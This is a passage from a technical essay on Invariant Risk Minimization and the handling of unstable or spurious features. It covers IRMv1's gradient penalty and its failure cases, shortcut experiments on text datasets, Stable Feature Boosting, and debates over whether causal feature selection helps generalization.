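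An environment here means a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Each hospital, year or genre of text could be one. Researchers often shuffle data from different environments together and lose the record of which environment each example came from. MNIST, a popular dataset of handwritten digits, mixes the work of different writers, so nobody can use it to check which patterns hold for every writer.

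The word "not" is a problem for this approach. It means the same thing in two sources, but its link to contradiction can be stronger in one than in the other just because the sources contain different mixes of sentences.

### The two-level objective

IRM divides a predictor into two parts. A function $\Phi$ turns the input into a representation, and a classifier $w$ turns the representation into a prediction. Write $w \circ \Phi$ for the two in sequence and $R^e(w \circ \Phi)$ for their average loss in environment $e$. The objective is

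$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e.$$

Minimizing the sum alone would be ordinary training, or ERM, with equal weight on each environment. The added condition requires $w$ to be the best classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each environment separately, where $\bar{w}$ stands for any possible classifier. The problem therefore has two levels: an outer search over representations and, for each representation, an inner search in every environment for the best classifier.

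If $\Phi$ retains the grass, the best classifier for the second country relies on it more than the best classifier for the first. No single $w$ is best in both, so the condition rules this $\Phi$ out. For the usual loss functions, the condition amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for any two environments and every value $h$ that occurs in both. Two examples with the same representation must have the same expected label, wherever they come from. A representation that discards everything also satisfies this, and only the loss in the first part of the objective counts against it.

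Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the condition with a number $Y$ that equals its cause $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $X_2$ that equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. When $X_1$ is the only input, its best weight is 1 in every environment. With both inputs, the best weight on $X_2$ is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 when $\sigma^2$ is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20. IRM drops $X_2$ because this weight changes between environments. Dropping it protects the predictor if somebody later sets $X_2$ to a million, but if nobody does, the average squared error rises from about 0.9 to 10 when $\sigma^2 = 10$.

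### The gradient penalty

The two-level problem is very hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version, IRMv1, in three steps. They first replace the strict condition with a penalty for each environment, which grows as $w$ moves away from that environment's best classifier.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" penalizes the slope of the loss at $w$, which is zero when $w$ is optimal. Penalizing the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment works badly. As $\Phi$ shrinks an unstable feature towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight on it, so the distance jumps at the point where the feature disappears.

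One loophole remains. Shrinking $\Phi$ and enlarging $w$ by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged but can push the penalty towards zero. They close it by fixing $w$ at the number 1 and letting $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

In this formula, $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient $\nabla_{w \mid w=1}$ measures how scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would change the loss in environment $e$. If it isn't zero, the model is too confident or not confident enough for that environment. Squaring the gradient makes both errors count. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of the penalty relative to accuracy, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM.

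The penalty is useless when the environments are identical. If two environments have the same distribution, the best classifier for any representation is the same in both, and ERM's solution already has zero slope, since otherwise rescaling its outputs would lower the loss. Two random halves of one dataset have this problem. Splitting by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can destroy the relation one hopes to find. In an extreme case, splitting inference pairs by their labels would make every word look unstable.

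"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests IRMv1 on digits colored red or green. The label marks whether a digit is below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A model trained on gray images reached about 73% in both, so IRM recovered most of the accuracy available from the digit's shape.

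### When the method fails

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model in which the label generates some features the same way in every environment and others in a way that varies. They call the second kind environmental rather than spurious, because a feature that the label causes has a real connection to it. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, the full IRM objective finds the best invariant predictor only when the number of training environments exceeds the number of environmental dimensions, $E > d_e$. With fewer environments, some blend of environmental features has the same optimal weight in all of them and also lowers the training loss, so IRM selects a predictor that uses it. Text representations have hundreds of dimensions, but few projects have that many environments.

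In the nonlinear case, they construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and all features elsewhere. Its penalty is exponentially small in $d_e$. But in a sufficiently different environment it behaves like ERM, and if the environmental correlations reverse there, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. The proof shows that such a solution exists and scores well, but not that training will find it. Still, a low penalty is only weak evidence that a model has dropped the unstable features.

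Another weakness of IRMv1 is that it checks only one overall multiplier, which is a looser test than checking every possible classifier. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the colored digits to two bits. The shape bit agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The color bit agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The paper calculates the following losses, where always answering zero would score 0.50.

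| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| The linear form that IRMv1 approximates | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear form relies on color even more than ERM does. Its predictor is overconfident when the two bits agree and underconfident when they disagree, and these errors cancel in the slope. Adding any number of environments in which color agrees with the label more than 72% of the time doesn't change the solution. Small sampling errors, however, can change a solution greatly. In another example, Kamath and colleagues shifted the probabilities in three environments by at most half a percentage point, and the linear form's solution changed from a good invariant predictor to one that always outputs zero.

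IRM can also reject good evidence when a label is more common in some sources than in others. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens in tasks where the label produces the text, as a reviewer's opinion produces a review. Suppose a word occurs in 40% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones in every source. In a source where half the reviews are positive, 80% of those containing the word are positive. In a source where only a fifth are positive, the figure falls to 50%. The word fails the test because this percentage changes, even though people use the word the same way in both sources.

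### A feature that reverses with context

Context can similarly make a reliable feature fail. In this invented example, a feature $Z$ matches the label 90% of the time in context $C = 0$ and 10% in context $C = 1$. Both labels are equally common in each context. The two training environments differ only in how often $C = 1$ occurs.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with $C = 1$ | 10% | 40% |
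| $Z$ alone matches the label | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% |
| $Z$, reversed when $C = 1$, matches the label | 90% | 90% |

To see what IRMv1 does with $Z$ alone, write $Z$ and $Y$ as +1 or −1, let the prediction be $aZ$, and use half the squared error as the loss. The gradient in environment $e$ is then

$$\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w a Z - Y)^2\big] = a\,(a - \rho_e), \qquad \rho_e = \mathbb{E}[ZY].$$

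Since $\rho_e$ is twice the match rate minus one, it is 0.64 in the first environment and 0.16 in the second. The gradient is zero in both environments only if $a = 0$, so a large $\lambda$ removes $Z$ from the model, and its predictions are then no better than chance.

Let $S$ be +1 when $C = 0$ and −1 when $C = 1$, and let the prediction be $aZS$, which reverses $Z$ when $C = 1$. The average of $ZSY$ is 0.8 in both environments, so $a = 0.8$ makes both gradients zero, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. It is still right 90% of the time in a new environment where $C = 1$ in nine cases out of ten, while $Z$ alone would be right only 18% of the time.

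IRM's treatment of $Z$ thus depends on whether the representation can include the context. For "not", the context is how the premise relates to the rest of the hypothesis. A representation that captures this relation can keep "not" and pass the test, but one that records only whether the word occurs will probably fail if the sources contain different mixes of these cases.

If the classifier is linear, storing $C$ next to $Z$ isn't enough, and an earlier part of the model has to multiply them. Otherwise the prediction is a weighted sum of $Z$, $S$ and a constant, and working through the gradients shows that the only such sum without a penalty is zero.

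A representation can also include too much. If it identifies the source of every text, no value $h$ occurs in two environments, so the condition holds trivially. A classifier could then pass the test by learning a separate rule for each training hospital, and it would have no rule for a new one. The representation has to capture context that recurs across sources, such as the relation between a premise and a hypothesis.

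The test can also miss a real dependence on context. If 10% of the examples in both environments had $C = 1$, $Z$ alone would have matched 82% of the labels in each and passed the test. MNLI's genres may have this problem, because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for all of them under the same instructions and may have used "not" in much the same way in each. Grunenwald and colleagues report that Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) found little benefit from IRM when they used the genres as environments, and more when they built environments that differed in a known bias.

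In *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023), the model receives unlabeled examples from the current environment and adapts its predictions to them, which significantly improved accuracy on new environments. In the invented example, a model that couldn't determine $C$ for a single text might still infer from a batch of texts that $C = 1$ is common in that environment. If it then reversed $Z$ for every text, it would be right 82% of the time instead of 18%.

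In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) consider constraints like IRM's hard to scale to large language models. They instead write each reasoning problem in four versions, from mathematics, medicine, law and science, and weaken parameter updates that are inconsistent across the versions. Accuracy on unfamiliar problems was up to 14.3 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. But inconsistency indicates a shortcut only if a feature should be used the same way in all four fields. The word "positive" should not be, because it means greater than zero in an equation but signs of disease in a cancer test.

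### Three kinds of shortcut in text

Large benchmark comparisons have mostly failed to show that IRM beats ERM, but they seldom control how a shortcut arises or how much it varies. Grunenwald and colleagues controlled both. They used a frozen DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers. They then trained a single linear layer on those numbers, once with ERM and once with IRMv1 at $\lambda = 100$, so only the objective differed.

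The three tasks were to tell helpful from unhelpful book reviews on Amazon, to sort news articles from the AG News dataset into four topics, and to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions on IMDB. In each, the researchers created a shortcut in three ways:

- **The label generates the feature.** They inserted a word that depends on the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before every "the", "of" and similar word. It agreed with the label in 70% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other.
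- **A hidden variable drives both.** This variable influenced the label and also determined the inserted word, which misreported it 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection links them.** They inserted nothing but chose examples so that an existing property matched the label in 70% or 90% of cases. The property was the star rating for books and the length of the text in the other two tasks.

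In the final test, they reversed each shortcut completely. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ERM first and IRM second.

| Shortcut | Task | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4 / 75.8 | 11.7 / 67.2 |
| | AG News | 81.0 / 76.9 | 41.7 / 79.8 |
| | IMDB | 81.2 / 79.0 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Hidden variable | Amazon | 86.9 / 83.3 | 50.1 / 63.8 |
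| | AG News | 86.2 / 74.5 | 24.4 / 69.9 |
| | IMDB | 74.0 / 71.8 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection | Amazon | 84.3 / 78.8 | 54.4 / 72.1 |
| | AG News | 92.6 / 88.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 |
| | IMDB | 79.4 / 71.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on data like the training data and gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points when the shortcut reversed. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the shortcut reverses. If future data mixed cases like the training data with cases like the reversed test, IRM would score higher overall on the IMDB task with inserted words once about 4% of cases were reversed. On the news data, where the shortcut was article length, about 36% of cases would have to be reversed.

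The researchers also varied how much the two training environments differed. When there was no difference, IRM behaved like ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and larger differences tended to help more. When the researchers flipped more of the labels at random, ERM relied more on the shortcut, while IRM's accuracy changed little.

These results are good evidence that IRM can remove a feature whose instability is visible in the training data, but not that every removed feature was worthless. The words "moon" and "sun" have nothing to do with whether a review is helpful, but a star rating might, as in Veitch and colleagues' example of the enthusiastic reviewer. The researchers made the rating unstable here by the way they sampled the reviews. Because the encoder was frozen and the classifier was linear, the model could use a feature together with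 its context only if DistilBERT had already combined them.

### Gender in biographies and actors in film reviews

Grunenwald and colleagues then used Bias in Bios, a dataset of online biographies in which gender and occupation are correlated without any inserted words. They built ten tasks, each pairing a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, such as physician and nurse. They resampled the biographies so that 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other had the typical gender for their profession, while nobody in the test data did. Average accuracy was 43.35% with ERM and 78.78% with IRM, and IRM did better on every pair.

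IRM's gain over ERM was larger for the five pairs of similar professions (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five dissimilar ones (from 58.4% to 85.3%), presumably because ERM relies more on gender when the rest of the text is less informative. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM's 47.1% was far above ERM's 8.4% but no better than guessing. The researchers also used a penalty weight of 1,000 and flipped a quarter of the training labels, which made ERM unusually likely to rely on gender. The averages therefore describe IRM under severe conditions, and a classifier trained on the original biographies would probably have less to gain.

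A model that ignores gender loses little knowledge about what people do for a living. Actors' names are less clear-cut, because a language model has already learned associations with them. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) designed ActorCorr, a set of film reviews in which a program replaces some of the actors' names. Grunenwald and colleagues used the program to insert a name in 5% of the training reviews. In one environment, Morgan Freeman always appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. In the other, the pairing held 85% of the time. They tested each review unmodified, with the matching name, and with the misleading name.

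| Version of the review | ERM | IRM, $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.759 | 0.716 |
| Matching name | 0.870 | 0.726 |
| Misleading name | 0.574 | 0.671 |

They measure sensitivity as the accuracy lost when a misleading name replaces the original, averaged over positive and negative reviews. This loss fell from 0.186 with ERM to 0.049 with IRM, but accuracy on unmodified reviews also fell, from 0.759 to 0.716. Those reviews contain no inserted names, so the penalty also weakened something that the classifier used to judge ordinary reviews.

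The 0.049 average also makes the removal look more complete than it was, as Grunenwald and colleagues caution, because two opposite effects partly cancel in it. A misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 0.148 but raised it on positive reviews by 0.051. The model had begun to treat Sandler's name as a sign of a good review. The last column of this table averages the sizes of the two effects, ignoring their signs.

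| Training | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews | Signed average | Average size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.221 | 0.151 | 0.186 | 0.19 |
| IRM, $\lambda = 50$ | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.08 |
| IRM, $\lambda = 75$ | 0.124 | −0.001 | 0.061 | 0.06 |
| IRM, $\lambda = 100$ | 0.148 | −0.051 | 0.049 | 0.10 |

By this measure, the strongest penalty cut the effect of the names by about half rather than three quarters, and $\lambda = 75$ did better. Accuracy across all three versions of the reviews was also higher with $\lambda = 75$ than with the strongest penalty (0.726 against 0.704). A mild penalty of 10 raised accuracy slightly above ERM's (0.745 against 0.739) but left most of the sensitivity to names in place. When the names appeared in 25% of the training reviews, $\lambda = 50$ was the best compromise, so a developer can't simply reuse the setting from one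 dataset on another.

### Invariance as a criterion of truth

David Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, concedes that evidence for its superiority over ERM was limited, but defends the idea behind it much more broadly. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that the truth of a statement depends on its invariance rather than its likelihood. Language models learn to produce probable text, which can be false. A model would be likely to output that Berlin is the capital of France if its training text repeated the claim often enough. Improbable statements can also be true, as when someone wins the lottery. On this account, we believe that Paris is the capital because newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias all agree.

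The account comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, for whom an objective fact is one that stays the same under all admissible transformations, such as changes of observer or method of measurement. Lopez-Paz treats environments as these transformations and restates IRM's condition as

$$Y \perp E \mid \phi(X),$$

where $E$ is the environment and $\phi$ the representation. Once the representation is known, learning where an example came from provides no further information about its label.

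The argument against likelihood is convincing, but the positive proposal depends on which transformations count as admissible. Lopez-Paz accepts that nobody can list them in advance, and cites the philosopher James Woodward's point that a claim of invariance is incomplete until it specifies the changes under which the relation holds. Nozick answers that scientists revise their facts and their list of transformations together. This plausibly describes science, but it gives a developer no rule for choosing environments.

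Statements that are true only in a particular context are hard to classify by invariance. "Donald Trump is president of the United States" was true in 2019 and false in 2022. If years are environments, the statement isn't invariant, so under a strict reading, it was never an objective fact. But "Donald Trump was president in 2019" is true no matter when someone asks. Lopez-Paz gives a similar example from physics. He calls an object's length subjective because it depends on the observer's motion, but all observers can agree on its length relative to a stated frame of reference.

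His central principle, "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations," allows this repair. Adding the year to the question does what adding $C$ to the representation did for $Z$. So the criterion can accommodate context-dependent truths, provided we apply it to complete claims and not to fragments. But it can't supply the missing context. The failure of $Z$ on its own shows that something is wrong, but not whether $Z$ is worthless or merely incomplete.

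The same issue affects the procedure that Lopez-Paz sketches for language models. A model lists perspectives that could change the answer to a question, answers from each, and extracts what the answers have in common. For a question about a patient's symptoms, the perspectives might be those of three medical specialists. This could expose answers that depend only on how someone phrased the question. But if the perspectives on "Who is president?" are 2019 and 2022, the answers share nothing useful. Lopez-Paz would have the model abstain in such a case, although naming the president in each year would be just as true and more informative. He acknowledges that comparing too many perspectives can leave an empty answer.

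He himself makes one exception, advising against using periods of time as environments for models that keep learning after release, because such models would then reject new facts that weren't true earlier.

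## What a predictor gives up by dropping an unstable feature

A model can use a feature whose meaning reverses with context if it can also represent the context, but often it can't. A sarcastic review may contain nothing that marks it as sarcastic, and a medical record may not show which clinic it came from. The developer must then choose between letting the model treat the feature the same way in every context and making it drop the feature.

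### The break-even point

In this invented example, a stable feature gives the right label 75% of the time everywhere. An unstable feature is right 90% of the time in ordinary conditions and 10% of the time in inverted ones, and nothing in the input shows which conditions apply. Both labels are equally common. If a share $q$ of all cases is inverted, a predictor that follows the unstable feature has an accuracy of

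$$0.9(1-q) + 0.1q = 0.9 - 0.8q.$$

It beats the stable feature as long as

$$0.9 - 0.8q > 0.75, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < \frac{0.15}{0.8} = 0.1875.$$

| Share of inverted cases | Follow the unstable feature | Follow the stable feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 75% |
| 10% | 82% | 75% |
| 18.75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 10% | 75% |

Dropping the unstable feature lowers accuracy by 15 points if inverted conditions never occur, and raises it only if they make up more than 18.75% of use. Above 81.25%, the best fixed rule is to predict the opposite of what the unstable feature indicates. Using both features doesn't raise these accuracies, because the predictor has to follow one of them whenever they disagree.

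Suppose the developer expects 5% inverted cases on average but can't rule out a customer with 40%. To maximize average accuracy, the developer would keep the unstable feature, because expected accuracy is 86% with it and 75% without it. To maximize accuracy in the worst plausible case, the developer would drop it, because accuracy with the feature falls to 58% when 40% of cases are inverted. Since accuracy is linear in $q$, the average objective depends only on the expected share of inverted cases, and the worst-case objective only on the largest share the developer considers plausible. Two developers can therefore agree on all the accuracies and still disagree about whether to remove the feature.

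The average also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. When 10% of cases are inverted, a predictor that uses the unstable feature is 7 points more accurate, but half of its errors fall on the inverted cases. If those cases all come from one group of people, the predictor is nearly always wrong about them.

Real classifiers can present the same choice. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained classifiers to model how probable the whole input is under each label, which forces them to learn every feature and not just the shortcut. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity, an ordinarily trained classifier scored 90.6% overall and 53.3% on its worst-performing group, while the generative classifier scored 79.8% and 61.4%. Which model is better therefore depends on whether the goal is average or worst-group accuracy.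 The tradeoff didn't appear on Waterbirds, an image dataset with misleading backgrounds, where the generative classifier did better both overall (96.8% against 88.8%) and on the worst group (79.4% against 32.2%). But it can also occur in large models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that as the share of misleading examples in their fine-tuning data grew, two vision-language models got better at images with misleading cues and worse at ordinary ones.

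### Learning to read the feature in a new environment

A developer who can collect unlabeled examples from the new environment may be able to recover the lost 15 points. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) proposes a method for this called Stable Feature Boosting (SFB). SFB uses the stable feature to give the examples provisional labels, and the model learns from these how the unstable feature relates to the correct label in the new environment.

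During training, SFB uses labeled data from several environments to learn two separate sets of features. A penalty such as IRM's keeps the first set stable, and another penalty pushes the two sets to be independent once the label is known. The developer then calibrates the stable predictor, so that it is right in 75% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 75%. In the new environment, SFB takes these steps:

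1. The stable predictor gives each unlabeled example a probability, which serves as a provisional label $\hat{Y}$.
2. From these probabilities, the algorithm estimates how often the provisional labels are right when the true label is 0 ($\epsilon_0$) and when it is 1 ($\epsilon_1$).
3. It trains a new classifier to predict the provisional labels from the unstable features $X_U$ alone. Including the stable features $X_S$ would be useless, because they already predict their own provisional labels perfectly.
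4. It corrects this classifier for the errors in the provisional labels:

$$\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_U] = \frac{\Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid X_U] + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

5. It combines the two predictions by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the label's overall frequency, which both predictions already include.

In the invented example, suppose every case in the new environment is inverted. Provisional labels drawn with the stable predictor's probabilities are right 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$). When the unstable feature points to label 1, the true label is 1 in only 10% of cases, and the provisional label is 1 in $0.625 \times 0.1 + 0.375 \times 0.9 = 40\%$. The correction recovers the true 10% from this 40%, since $(0.40 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 10\%$. The combined predictor then reverses the unstable feature and is right 90% of the time, although it was trained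 on much less accurate labels. This works because the errors in the provisional labels don't depend on the unstable feature and average out over many examples. A weaker stable predictor needs more unlabeled data, but any predictor better than chance is enough in principle.

SFB learns one reading of the unstable feature per environment. If 20% of the cases in the new environment were inverted, that feature would be right 74% of the time, and SFB would do no better than the stable feature. SFB therefore works better for a hospital whose records all follow the same unfamiliar convention than for a word such as "not", whose effect changes from one sentence to the next.

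The method also depends on conditional independence,

$$X_S \perp X_U \mid Y, E,$$

which means that within an environment $E$, once the label is known, neither set of features gives information about the other. Eastwood and colleagues show with two coin flips that this assumption can't simply be dropped. Let $X_S$ and $X_U$ be independent and equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one world, the label is 1 only if both are 1. In another, it is 1 only if $X_S = 1$ and $X_U = 0$. The unlabeled data are identical in the two worlds, and so is the relation between $X_S$ and the label, so no algorithm can tell from this information which world it is in. Working through SFB's formulas gives a probability of 25% for label 1 whatever $X_U$ is. The algorithm would conclude that $X_U$ is worthless, when in fact it settles the label in every case where $X_S = 1$.

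Negation has this structure too. Once we know that a pair is a contradiction, we can largely infer how the premise relates to the rest of the hypothesis from whether the hypothesis contains "not". A method that learns about the word and its context separately will therefore miss how they combine.

On synthetic data with a stable feature that was right 75% of the time and an unstable one that was right only 10% of the time in the test environment, ERM scored 9.9%, IRM 74.9% and SFB 89.2%. SFB also scored 88.6% on a second synthetic dataset, even though the stable feature directly influenced the unstable one, which violates the theory's assumption. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been weak in the test environment or that some milder condition is enough. On the colored digits, SFB scored 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labeled test data. The gains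 were smaller on real images. For models trained on other styles of picture, accuracy on sketches was about 65% with ERM or IRM and 71.8% with SFB. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, all methods performed about equally well once tuned.

### When the removed feature was redundant

In the cases so far, dropping the unstable feature has reduced accuracy because it carried information that the stable one lacked. This happens whenever the stable features are noisy. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) shows that when researchers measure the causes of a label with error, even a well-specified linear predictor gives some weight to features that don't cause the label.

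*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the remaining features fully determine the target. In its noiseless setting, core features $z$ determine both the target, $y = \theta^\top z$, and the spurious feature, $s = \beta^\top z$, so removing $s$ leaves $z$ intact. However, there are more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Training selects the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do.

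Take three core features with true weights $\theta = (2, 2, 2)$ and let $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. The only training example is $z = (1, 0, 0)$, which has $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without $s$, the model puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on the others. With $s$, it can fit the example with a smaller sum of squared weights by putting a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$. Substituting the formula for $s$ turns this second model into $2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. Although $z_2$ and $z_3$ are both zero in the training example, the model with $s$ gives them weights of 2 and $-2$, while the model without $s$ gives them both 0.

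| | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model without $s$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with $s$ | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The model with $s$ gets $z_2$ exactly right by luck and $z_3$ badly wrong. Removing $s$ therefore hurts groups of people who differ mainly in $z_2$ and helps those who differ mainly in $z_3$. More generally, let $\hat{w}$ be the weight that the full model puts on $s$, and let $A$ describe how much the test group varies in the directions that the training data don't cover. Khani and Liang's condition for the full model to be more accurate is equivalent to

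$$\hat{w}^2\, \beta^\top A\, \beta < 2\hat{w}\, \beta^\top A\, \theta.$$

The left side is the error that guessing with $\beta$ adds, and the right side is the error it prevents when $\beta$ resembles $\theta$ in those directions. Because $A$ differs between groups, removing the same feature can help one group and hurt another.

Balancing the data doesn't prevent this. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, $\theta = (1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $\beta = (1, 1, -1, -1)$, and the two training inputs are $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$. Both have $s = 1$, but $y$ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so $s$ alone gives no information about $y$. They choose two test inputs with these same values of $s$ and $y$ on which the full model does worse than the model without $s$. But on $(0,-2,1,-4)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$, which also have $s = 1$ and $y = 1$ and 0 respectively, the full model makes no error, while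 the model without $s$ predicts 0 for both. Knowing how $s$ and $y$ are distributed in training and testing is therefore not enough to tell whether removing $s$ will help.

Removing one spurious feature can also increase the model's reliance on another. Suppose $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are all 1 in the single training example, and $y$ is 2. The minimum-norm fit gives each feature a weight of 2/3. Without $s_1$, the weights on $z_1$ and $s_2$ rise to 1. Khani and Liang observed a similar effect in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where removing hair color made a lipstick detector more sensitive to earrings.

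Khani and Liang trained neural networks on CelebA, toxic comments and a synthetic image dataset. Removing the spurious feature $s$ lowered average accuracy, though the effect on individual groups ranged from a 30% gain to a 7% loss. The full models, which kept $s$, lost much of their accuracy when $s$ changed at test time. Khani and Liang then used the full model to label additional unlabeled examples and trained a model without $s$ on those labels. This second model had about the same average accuracy as the full model and did not depend on $s$. The method reverses the roles in SFB, because the teacher is the model that uses the suspect feature.

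The proofs cover noiseless linear regression, so they don't establish how much accuracy a language model would lose. They do show that removing information can reduce accuracy even when that information is redundant. The loss should be largest where training data are sparse relative to the number of features, as they are for many rare combinations of words.

### Causal features against all features

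Researchers often use worst-case reasoning to recommend that a model use only the causes of what it predicts. If all the direct causes are observed and their effect on the target stays the same, a predictor based on them has the lowest worst-case error when the inputs can shift by any amount. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested whether using only causes helps with the shifts that occur in ordinary tabular data.

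The researchers collected 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data for each task divided naturally into environments, such as regions of the United States, and one or more of these were held out for testing. The researchers sorted each task's features using published research and expert advice. They called a feature "causal" only if it almost certainly affected the target and it was hard to argue that the target affected it. The broader "arguably causal" group added features with plausible effects on the target or effects in both directions. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features were causal, including education and former smoking. The arguably causal group contained 17, including those 4 as well as obesity and diet. Another 6, such as high blood pressure, were probably consequences of the disease.

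Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. Up to error bars, the results were:

- All features gave the best accuracy in both the training and the new environments in 16 of 16 tasks.
- The arguably causal features beat the smaller causal set in 16 of 16 tasks.
- Models restricted to causal features essentially predicted the most common label in 7 tasks.
- Accuracy fell significantly less between environments with all features than with causal ones in 7 tasks. The causal set had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where it predicted the most common label.
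- Adding probable consequences of the target to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all 5 tasks that had them, even though those consequences were no better than a constant guess by themselves.

They also tried IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. To check their sorting, they drew 500 random subsets of features per task, and almost none significantly beat the full set. The exceptions came from a task predicting whether students answer questions correctly. All of these subsets lacked the feature for the skill being tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

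The comparison is somewhat unfair to causal predictors because the conservative causal sets are sometimes tiny, with only 5 of 7,491 features for hospital mortality. The arguably causal sets are a better test, and they lost much less accuracy. In 15 of 16 tasks, their drop in accuracy between environments was indistinguishable from that of all features. This suggests that the extra features mostly improved accuracy without making it drop more between environments.

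Defenders of invariance reply that the study removed the wrong features. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at how much each feature's relation to the target changed between environments in three of the tasks. Many of the largest changes were for features classed as causal, such as race and place of birth when predicting income, while the relations of many non-causal features hardly changed. A model that used all features therefore had many stable ones that the causal model lacked. In a simulation, a linear model trained on all features did better than one trained only on a causal feature when the non-causal relations stayed the same, and worse when those relations changed sign.

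Their reply defends the principle that stable features transfer well, but it weakens the practical advice. If careful researchers try to pick causes and end up with unstable features, calling a feature causal is a poor guide to whether a model should keep it. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, add that most popular tests lack the harmful shifts that invariance protects against. Nastl and Hardt also accept the theory, but say its supporters should find real datasets where causal methods perform better. In terms of the invented example, the two sides disagree mainly about whether real applications lie above or below 18.75%.

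### Hidden causes that differ between environments

A true cause of the target can look unstable when something else affects both. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of Nastl and Hardt's result to such hidden confounders, whose distribution changes from place to place.

Suppose $Y = X - 3U$, where $U$ is hidden and also raises $X$. In one environment, $U$ is always 0 and $X$ averages 0. In another, $U$ is always 2 and $X$ averages 2. Within each environment, $Y$ rises by 1 whenever $X$ rises by 1, but $Y$ averages 0 in the first environment and −4 in the second. If $X$ has a variance of 0.25 in each environment and both supply the same amount of data, a line fitted to the pooled data has a slope of −1.4, so even its sign is wrong. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. An invariance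 test would also reject $X$, because the same value of $X$ goes with a $Y$ that is 6 lower in the second environment.

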